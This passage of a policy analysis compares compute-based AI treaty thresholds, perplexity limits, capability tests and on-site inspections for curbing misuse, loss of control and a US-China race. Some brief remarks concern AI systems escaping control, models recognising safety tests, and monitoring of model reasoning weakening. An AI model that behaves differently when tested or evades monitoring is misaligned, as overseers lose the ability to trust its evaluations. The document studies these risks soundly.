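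By contrast, MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty says that members would review the treaty every three years, but it would have no end date. Any amendment would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in force, at least until the other withdrew. This protects better against a premature restart, but Finke favors a shorter commitment because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a state that sees no legal way out is more likely to cheat.

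The two plans also differ on withdrawal. MIRI would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to cooperate with steps to remove its ability to build superintelligence. A government that was leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Finke proposes four months' notice, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has completed a frontier data centre. If a state outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, he wants the signatories to be able to respond before it did. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

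## Does a training compute limit slow a race between states?

Finke kept his notice period short because an outsider might catch up before the signatories could respond. Governments in a race similarly judge a compute limit by where it leaves them relative to their rival. A cap on the size of training runs would stop the United States and China from competing to build ever larger models, but it would not limit how many models they train, how many copies they run or how fast they improve their methods. The United States would also give up more than China, because American companies have far more chips.

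### Months of lead

A racing state cares less about how good its AI is than about whether its rival's is better. It also watches how quickly the order could change. Americans usually measure their lead in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks put it at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

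Nobody has settled how long a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington gave no clear answer when asked, though in practice the answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". Amodei has written that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, and should therefore keep it as large as possible. His company, Anthropic, has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If a country has to speed up to gain a sufficient lead before slowing down, and nobody specifies how large that lead must be, it may never slow down.

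A lead of a few months matters because of what the leading state might do with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the fear of falling behind could lead to war. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, one state could gain a decisive advantage before its rival reacted. Some analysts worry that this state could find the other's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. But a government that feared its rival would succeed might still be quick to use force in a crisis.

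Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about which was stronger, and both expect to win a war. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so some of the pressure on Washington may come from a race that China has not joined.

### What a shared ceiling changes

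A training cap would give both governments a limit they could check. Without one, each has to guess how large a model the other is preparing. Data centres take many months to build and large runs take weeks or months, so a government that waits to see its rival's next model falls months behind. It therefore starts building early, and its rival does the same on noticing the construction. If neither side may train above 10^24 FLOP, starting early gains nothing, because neither can get to a larger model first.

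The cap equalises only part of the lead, however. If C is the training compute of a state's largest run and A is the efficiency of its methods, the ratio of effective compute between two states is

(C₁ / C₂) × (A₁ / A₂)

When both states train at the cap, they use the same amount of compute, so only more efficient training methods can give either side an advantage. If one state's methods are a year ahead and efficiency triples every year, its best run has three times the effective compute of its rival's.

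Rival states can estimate each other's training compute from satellite images and chip sales, but they can hardly observe the quality of each other's methods. A lead in methods may not last long, which should reassure the state that is behind. Epoch AI describes how knowledge can spread from companies with many chips to companies with few, as researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct an idea from public information. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others work hard to copy it. But a lead in methods can also grow suddenly and in secret, unlike a lead in chips. A cap would remove the lead in training compute, which is easiest to measure, so any remaining lead would be in methods, which governments are most likely to misjudge.

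Both states would also keep their chips. A state with 100,000 H100s would need about a month for a run a hundred times larger than the MIRI draft allows. In theory, a state with 1.6 million could finish the same run in under two days, though connecting them all for a single run would be a very hard engineering problem. Inspectors on site would notice, but a state that had decided to break the agreement could expel them. Each side would therefore have to watch how soon the other could break out of the agreement, and the side with fewer chips would have far more reason to worry.

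### Why the side with more chips gives up more

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the leading US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks that Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months by distilling American models, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures.

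Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. A cap on run size would cancel the doublings, at least for the largest run. To see who gives up what, suppose that an American company could afford a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and a Chinese company one of 10^26:

| Cap (FLOP) | American company's largest run shrinks by | Chinese company's largest run shrinks by |
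|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1.6 times | Not at all |
| 10^26 | 16 times | Not at all |
| 10^25 | 160 times | 10 times |
| 10^24 | 1,600 times | 100 times |

At the higher caps, only the American company has to shrink its training run. At the lower caps both companies do, but the American company has to cut its run by a factor 16 times as large. A Chinese negotiator would see the rule as fair because both sides have the same limit, while an American negotiator would see it as the loss of an advantage that cost hundreds of billions of dollars to build.

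The 13-month estimate is rough. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and its article suggests copying saves Chinese companies somewhat more than six and a half months. They can also wait until last year's training data and reinforcement learning environments become cheap, and learn from techniques that American companies have already shown to work. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar overall figure in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation.

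The 16-fold figure is also only one way to compare the two countries. War on the Rocks puts the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at roughly three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%. By the same arithmetic, that fivefold advantage would amount to about seven and a half months. The gap between leading laboratories is probably the better guide to who can train the largest model, while the national shares are more useful for judging who can run the most AI.

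The United States would not immediately lose its lead under a cap, because it would keep its existing models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments. Under a cap, Chinese developers would eventually run out of new American models to copy.

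American policy is increasing what the United States would give up by accepting the same compute cap as China. Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American laboratories have made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen to nine months as a result. Amodei wants a large lead so that the United States has room to slow down. But with a larger lead, the United States would also give up more by accepting a shared cap.

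### Where the competition would go

A cap on the compute used in each training run does not limit the number of runs. In a year at 40% utilisation, a state with 1.6 million H100s could complete about 20,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, sixteen times as many as a rival with 100,000. Neither state could train a bigger model than the other, but the state with more chips could train thousands of specialised models for codebreaking, weapons design or intelligence analysis, and try far more variations of each.

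Under the limit, better methods would be the only remaining source of advantage in the largest training run, so both governments would have strong reason to use their spare chips to improve them. A state with sixteen times the chips could test sixteen times as many ideas and tolerate more failures. Its methods would not necessarily improve sixteen times as fast, because talent and luck also matter.

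Inference would matter most for economic and military strength. If two states had equally good models, a state that could run sixteen million copies would be more powerful than one that could run one million. The extra copies could write more software, search more networks for flaws and process more surveillance data. If the models were good enough to do AI research, the extra copies would also speed up work on algorithms.

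American companies have already moved much of their effort away from pre-training without any treaty. Hindustan Times reports that they now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Even if a treaty counted every stage of training, its limit would apply to the final reinforcement learning run but not to the experiments leading up to it.

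The side with more compute keeps its full advantage in all of these activities, which favours the United States. Beijing could reasonably object that the cap makes the two countries equal only in the size of their training runs, where competition has stopped, while the Americans can still run more experiments, deploy more copies and potentially break out of the treaty sooner. This objection is sound, and so is the American complaint that the cap favours China. A negotiator might use this, since each side could tell its own public that the other had given up more.

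Competition in these inputs might still be slower and safer than competition in scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some algorithmic gains depend on ever larger runs, and a state that cannot build a larger model has less reason to rush a model into use untested. But research on methods is easier to hide than a data centre, so inspectors would struggle to enforce MIRI's proposed ban on it.

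### When the AI is safe and the balance is not

Even if an agreement did everything MIRI hopes for and no AI system ever escaped human control, the two governments could still fear each other. An AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would be more useful for finding submarines or breaking into command networks than one that might disobey. Making AI safe could even remove a reason for restraint, because both governments now fear losing control of it.

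In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) treat loss of control and stability between states as separate problems. The guarantees would come from an extra processor on each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or restrict what it could do. For loss of control, Aarne and Petrie consider using the chips to verify or enforce safety rules for training and testing, and for stability between states, a different set of guarantees that would protect the balance of power and each country's sovereignty.

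A guarantee about the balance of power would conflict with a guarantee of sovereignty. The first would have to limit how much AI a state could use against its rivals, while the second would stop outsiders from interfering with a state's own computers. A cap on training compute provides neither, because it limits what a model can do for whoever holds it but not how many copies each side may run or for what purpose.

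### The missile launchers of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union once limited a quantity they could count but left a more important one free to grow. Their Interim Agreement of May 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles on land and at sea for five years. Each side could check the other without inspectors by counting silos and submarines from satellites. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more than 2,300 launchers, including those under construction, and the United States with about 1,700.

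But Article IV of the agreement allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles in those launchers. The United States had already begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By 1975 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads in total. The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles in the mid-1970s. Both countries added thousands of warheads while the number of launchers was frozen. The new missiles also made a first strike more tempting, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

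Better training methods could undermine a FLOP cap as multiple warheads undermined the launcher limit. Every state could stay under the cap while each permitted run produced a more powerful model. The problem may be worse for AI in two ways. The weight a missile can lift limits how many warheads it can carry, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on training methods. Multiple warheads also had to undergo flight tests that the other side could watch, whereas a new training method leaves no such trace. The next agreement, SALT II of 1979, used the flight tests by counting every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them.

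The United States could accept a freeze that left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers partly because the freeze did not count warheads and bombers, where the United States was ahead. In the same way, the United States might accept an equal ceiling on training runs because it would keep its lead in experiments and inference. The Soviet Union responded to the freeze by catching up in warheads, and China would have a similar reason to build up whatever a compute treaty left out.

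### Limiting the total

A treaty could prevent some of this shift by limiting all the computation available to each side. Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres may be built, though he names no figure. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he argues that self-improving AI will need massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it considerably. At roughly one kilowatt each, a gigawatt would power about a million H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation could perform 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. The limit would cover that computation whether the owner used it for one large run, thousands of small ones or inference.

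Wenger thinks companies would gain from a training compute limit, because they spend ever more on capacity while their customers are years away from making full use of current models. He concedes that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction, but prefers a managed one now to a larger one later.

Wenger looks to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for verification. Under that treaty, states declare their facilities, account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. He thinks inspectors could track data centres and chips more easily than nuclear sites and materials. But the treaty's inspections mostly check countries that have given up nuclear weapons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be closer to having the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's arsenals, which the inspections were not designed to do.

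His proposal has a gap much like the one in Article IV. Newer chips perform more FLOP per watt, so an operator could replace the old chips in an existing building and gain computation without adding power. The limit also would not reduce existing capacity. If neither country could build more, the American advantage in chips would become permanent, and China would have little reason to agree. Equal allowances for new construction would slowly narrow that advantage, so Washington might refuse them.

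Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let AI companies keep building computing capacity but limit how they use it. They want companies to move compute out of capabilities work, which they define to include experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. This covers most of the activities that a cap on single training runs leaves unrestricted. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work and about a fifth to serve customers. After the change, those shares are 20% and 51%.

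The Institute for Progress's estimate can be used to gauge how much this would reduce the American lead. If only American companies made the change, and Chinese ones kept the split in the example, the American advantage in capabilities compute would fall from 16-fold to about fivefold. If each doubling of that advantage is worth a little over three months, the lead before distillation would shrink from 13 months to about seven and a half. American companies would give up 70% of their capabilities compute but less than half of their lead. ChinaTalk relies on this pattern when it concludes that a US slowdown through limits on compute would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

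The remaining lead would depend on how distillation works. If copying always recovered half of the lead, the United States would still be nearly four months ahead. If copying always recovered six and a half months, the lead would shrink to about one month. ChinaTalk predicts that copying will yield less when the leader has less to copy, which supports the four-month estimate. If China made the same change, the ratio between the two countries would stay at 16, so neither would lose its relative position. Beijing might well reject that, because it would be agreeing to stay behind.

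A limit on the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities allows more capabilities compute as the company's total compute grows. A company that cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% would be back at its original amount of capabilities compute once its total had grown 3.3-fold, so a lasting slowdown would need a limit on the total as well.

The plan depends on companies logging every workload with its chip-hours, user, chip type, model and data. A mix of AI systems and people would classify each workload. Each company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labelled as not advancing capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

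Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because it would create strong pressure to cheat. They worry most about companies using outside computers or mislabelling capabilities research, which can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They think further measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%. These rules apply to companies, which a regulator can punish for false reports. Between rival states, an auditor would have to judge from the other country's code and data whether an experiment made AI more capable or only safer, and neither government has an obvious reason to accept the other's judgement.

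## Can one threshold serve all three aims, or would another measure do better?

A limit on the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities might slow a race between states. It would do little to stop a criminal from fine-tuning a downloaded model, and a large enough company could stay within its share while training a model that nobody could control. The three aims call for different limits:

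| Aim | Height it favours | Cap or trigger | What to count | How efficiency gains damage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce misuse | Well below the level where dangerous abilities appear: about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if they appear at 10^26, and lower for biological models | Trigger, with the strictest duties for publishing weights | Each model, including its fine-tuning; biological models separately | A given ability costs less every year, so more people can reach it below the threshold |
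| Prevent loss of control | Below the unknown amount that an uncontrollable system would take; drafts range from 10^24 to 10^27 | Cap | Every stage of the largest run, further training of existing models, and inference once models can do AI research | One developer could build such a system within the cap |
| Slow a race | Any level that both sides can check, since equality matters more than height | Cap, the same for both sides | Total compute, or the part used to improve capabilities | Rivals compete on methods, which neither can observe |

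A cap of 10^24 FLOP, at the cautious end of the drafts on loss of control, would ban new models like Evo 2 and ESM3, which mostly help trained scientists. It would not affect AlphaFold or any open-weight model already downloaded, and the United States and China could each still complete thousands of smaller runs a year. A cap of 10^26 would be much easier to enforce, because a violator would need thousands of H100s for a year instead of a few dozen. But it would allow most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Anthropic's figures are right, and dangerous abilities might appear well below it.

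### One rule for different fears

A government that fears terrorists, one that fears superintelligence and one that fears its rival can all agree to the same compute threshold. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also had more than one aim. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its preamble mentions ending both the arms race and radioactive contamination. Fallout dropped because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, but each then carried out more tests than it had before the treaty. A compute threshold with several aims may likewise achieve only the one closest to what it measures.

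The aims can also share inspectors. The verifiers Baker and colleagues describe would have to look for undeclared clusters whether a treaty limited single runs or total compute. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips before they agree on any limit. A regulator concerned with misuse could use a register of chips to see which companies could train a large model. Inspectors could use it to help rule out a secret attempt at superintelligence, and each power could use it to judge how quickly the other could break out of the agreement. Three separate systems would cost more and require states to admit more foreign inspectors.

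A single threshold also burdens states outside the AI race. Under the MIRI draft, a government that wanted to train a model in its own language would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors even for a run costing a few thousand dollars, and could not exceed the cap. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine, but a general model for schools and public offices would qualify less easily. Such a government might reasonably see a rule designed to restrain the United States and China as a way to keep everyone else dependent on their models.

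States with different aims would also disagree about changing the threshold. A government worried about misuse would want to lower it every time algorithms improved. One worried about a race might prefer to leave it alone as long as both sides were bound equally, and one that wanted better medical models might ask to raise it. If they all have to accept a single threshold, they must renegotiate the original agreement at every revision.

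Most drafts avoid part of this problem by using several thresholds. The MIRI draft sets separate thresholds for approving a training run, banning one and further training an existing model, and it also limits unmonitored clusters. *A Narrow Path* combines a licence, a cap and a limit on speed. Negotiators could also add a trigger for open-weight models and a limit on total compute. The same inspectors could check all of these, and a state could accept some without the others. But several thresholds would take longer to negotiate than one and would give developers more boundaries to exploit.

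### A separate job for each threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would give compute an even smaller role. Regulators would use it only to pick out models that deserve scrutiny. Capability tests would then show when a developer had to add safety measures or pause. A risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be, would underlie both.

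Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

To apply this to AI, a regulator would trace the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose a government accepted at most a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that a model would cause a successful biological attack, and expected ten groups a year to try. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. If the developer kept the weights private and its safeguards stopped nine of the ten groups, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by ten times as much within the same risk limit. The government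 could therefore set a higher capability threshold for private models than for open ones.

These risk estimates are still very unreliable, and companies would have an incentive to make them too low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and want decisions to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also say that regulators should not use a compute threshold to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

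Their scheme suits misuse, where people can study past attacks and test how much a model helps. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because there is no record of such events and a capability test needs a trained model. A treaty could still use the scheme for models below a compute cap and keep the cap to prevent training runs that nobody is willing to risk. The scheme offers little help with a race between two states, where the danger comes from how their AI compares rather than from what one model can do to the public.

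### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would replace the FLOP count with a measure of the model itself. He published his proposal on the weekend of 21 November 2026, shortly after METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, with a plausible range from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, links the proposal at least partly to the news that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

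Pachocki thinks a model gets its intelligence from pre-training, and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out abilities the pre-trained base model already has. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes less space to store, and he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If he is right, a regulator can track the main source of new dangers by measuring how well base models predict text.

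OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports. The code is not public, so a model cannot do well by memorising it. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker in an OpenAI discussion joking that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the repository that holds the company's code.

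Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. The table also converts it to perplexity:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
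| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The figures are much lower than those for general text because code is more predictable.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated safety goal. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking AI behaviour to work less well as models improve. But he has not proposed a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

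He considers this urgent because AI may improve pre-training. After OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions arrived one after another. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning research as early as 2027, and that safety work would probably not keep up. He attributes only a smaller part of the sharp improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

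### What perplexity measures better than FLOP

A perplexity limit would not weaken when someone found a more efficient way to pre-train models, because the improvement would show up in the score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, described such an improvement in October 2026, when he told staff that the company's new base model, MAI-Base-2, beat the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

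After Pachocki's post, Microsoft measured its model on OpenAI's code and published a log-perplexity of 0.819. Suleyman then made the more modest claim that the model was in the same ballpark as OpenAI's base model. If his compute figure is right, a FLOP threshold set between the two models would have covered OpenAI's but not Microsoft's, while a perplexity limit would have treated them almost alike. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who for this reason considers perplexity a much better measure for pacing than compute.

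Experiments also support treating loss as a guide to ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain point. This fits Pachocki's account, but the models tested were far smaller than today's, and they were base models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

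A perplexity limit could also apply before training, based on a forecast of the model's loss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team, which develops models openly, publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 for a run of 10^23 FLOP in 2026, and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. Such an error is a problem for a regulator, because a run permitted to approach the limit might cross it. Developers can reduce this risk by measuring the loss throughout the run and stopping in time.

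### What perplexity misses

Reinforcement learning and extra inference improve a model without lowering its base perplexity, as GPT-4o and o1 showed, so a perplexity limit would push companies towards these methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov and his colleagues tried to estimate how much progress would remain if base-model perplexity stopped improving. They compared open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity but different release dates. These models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models over the same period (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether they measured perplexity on code, web text or other data.

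On this estimate, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or to a world where companies had to rely on post-training. The remaining speed is close to what Ho, Denain and colleagues' equation implies for a fixed FLOP cap. The two estimates use different models and scales, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives little reason to expect a perplexity cap to limit capability for much longer than a FLOP cap would.

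Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because the companies split text into tokens differently. A company that uses more and shorter tokens gets a lower loss per token. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they really are.

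Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.76 per token, for a total of 760. Another company's tokenizer splits the same file into 1,300 tokens. Its model predicts the file equally well, so its total loss is also 760, but its average is 0.58 per token. A rule against average losses below 0.70 per token would stop the second company and let the first continue, although their models are equally good.

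Suleyman suggests instead reporting bits per byte, the total loss divided by the length of the file. Both models in the example score 0.27. Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of test data. Microsoft could run OpenAI's test only because the two companies have a special relationship and use the same tokenizer. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, stresses that the number also depends on how the test text compares with the model's training data.

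Developers could easily get around a limit based on test scores. A company could leave much of the available code out of pre-training, score badly on a code test, and teach the model to program afterwards. Several secret tests covering different kinds of text would make this harder, but someone would have to choose them, keep them secret and run them on each company's base model. Pachocki himself considers code a poor test of GPT-2's and GPT-3's abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on.

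The scale is also uncertain. Code is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.3, getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 3 times more effective compute, using the exponent of 0.15 from the earlier scaling example. If the floor were 0.6, it would take about 46 times more. Negotiators who chose a limit of 0.69 would not know whether they were allowing months or years of progress.

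OpenAI's own trend may also contain errors. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures might not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

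Perplexity is harder to verify than compute, which makes it less suitable for a treaty. Inspectors can estimate how many FLOP a rival could perform by counting its chips, but they can learn the perplexity of its base model only by testing it, and a state that wanted to cheat could submit a weaker model. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a protein model could help design a virus. It suits an agreement between companies under one government better than one between the United States and China, and it is more relevant to loss of control than to the other two aims.

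### Capability tests and spending limits

Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, which would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning and could focus on dangerous skills such as hacking. O'Shei likewise wants checkpoints that test whether a model completes tasks, respects limits on its access and behaves safely in an isolated environment. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not named a specific test that could replace perplexity.

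How well testing works depends on the aim. Tests suit misuse because regulators can check for the ability they fear and vary the duties accordingly. For loss of control, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as models recognise tests more often, which Pachocki expects them to do. A state also learns little from a test result about how its rival's total AI strength compares with its own.

Lawmakers could also set a threshold on what a company spends. California's rejected safety bill of 2024, SB 1047, covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The state's current law uses a revenue test in place of the cost test. Such tests protect small developers well, but they are poor limits on capability. If the price of computation halves every two years and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the effective compute that a fixed sum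 can buy grows about 4.2-fold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over three years. The effective compute allowed under a FLOP limit would take about four years to grow that much.

A limit on a company's total AI spending would at least cover its experiments, its many small runs and its inference, all of which matter in a race. But prices are hard to compare across borders. A Chinese company might get cheap electricity from a local government, and a military laboratory might not pay for its chips at all. A government can audit the accounts of its own companies, but it has little reason to trust the accounts of a rival's companies.

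### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think inspectors could check much more than any single number can measure. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and visit data centres.

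Most AI companies already record much of this information, including employees' screens and keystrokes, so this would require little new technology. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for possible violations. They could start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were improving AI capabilities.

Inspection of this kind could enforce rules that limits on FLOP or perplexity cannot. Inspectors could limit how long AI agents work without human supervision and stop agents from starting training runs on their own. They could measure how much a model improved during post-training and forbid the company from using it if the gain was too large. They could also allow reinforcement learning for medicine while forbidding it for other skills. These powers would address loss of control most directly, and would let each state see more of what its rival was doing.

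Inspections would expose the secrets that give a company its lead. Choussat and Khoja argue that states can already steal most of these secrets by recruiting employees or hacking, so a rival would soon catch up in methods anyway. If they are right, the United States would lose little by admitting Chinese inspectors, but if American methods are better protected than they think, it would give up the part of its lead that a training cap leaves untouched.

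They compare their plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one, and the two countries hid the warheads' design under covers. But someone who reads an AI company's code learns how it works. Kahn reports that even Anthropic's recent agreement with METR, a friendly non-profit in the same country, barred METR from comparing the compute Anthropic used for improving capabilities with the amount it used for safety.

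Choussat and Khoja's plan also needs chip counting. Inspectors inside known companies cannot see a hidden project, so finding one would still require chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data. The inspectors would mainly help establish what the owner of a declared cluster does with it, which cannot be learned from chip counts.

### Keeping a compute number current

A treaty that uses a FLOP threshold needs a way to change it, and scheduled review is the simplest. California's Department of Technology will review the state's definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Miotti's draft treaty would have states meet every year, while MIRI's provides for a general review every three years. Between meetings, a fixed cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap would be 27 times weaker after three years. If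 it rose sixteenfold every year, the cap would be about 4,000 times weaker.

Negotiators could reduce this drift by writing an automatic yearly cut to the threshold into the treaty and requiring a vote to cancel it. A cut of two-thirds would offset a threefold gain in efficiency over the same year. If states deadlocked, the threshold would still fall, whereas under ordinary review it would stay the same while developers benefited from better methods.

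A treaty could also divide the starting cap by E, the measured gain in efficiency since the treaty began, so that negotiators would not have to guess the rate. To measure E, a technical body could fix a level of performance and record each year how much compute the most efficient developer needed to reach it. The body would only have to know whether a model reached that level. This avoids a problem raised in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a test score can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

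Perplexity may be more useful for tracking algorithmic efficiency than as a limit. The treaty body could choose a secret text, set a target in bits per byte, and measure the least compute a base model needs to reach it. If Microsoft did match OpenAI's base model with a quarter of the compute, the efficiency index E would rise fourfold and the compute cap would fall to a quarter of its previous level. The index would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, so a second measure would have to cover post-training.

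An indexed cap depends on accurate efficiency data. If efficiency rose tenfold a year but the body measured a threefold rise, the cap would be 11 times too high after two years. Developers would have a reason to hide their best methods, since a lower measured E would leave them a higher cap. Anthropic barred METR from publishing the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, which is close to the figure an index would need.

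A cap that holds capability constant has to fall over time, while a trigger that follows the most advanced models usually rises, so no single index could update both.

Delegation would let experts act between diplomatic meetings. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this faster than lawmakers could pass a new act, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments can each block an amendment.

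A treaty body would need clear instructions, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. States could agree on which AI abilities to prevent and leave experts to work out the corresponding number of FLOP. The experts would also have to consider enforcement, since a lower cap is of little use if inspectors cannot find the smaller clusters that could be used to break it.

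The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how states can give up some control over later changes to a treaty. Its members first try to agree unanimously on faster cuts in chemicals already covered. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes a majority of both developed and developing countries. A compute treaty could allow a similar vote to lower its cap, perhaps by no more than tenfold in any one year. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block a lasting change. That veto would make it easier for them to join, but either could keep the old cap while its own developers found ways to train stronger models below it.
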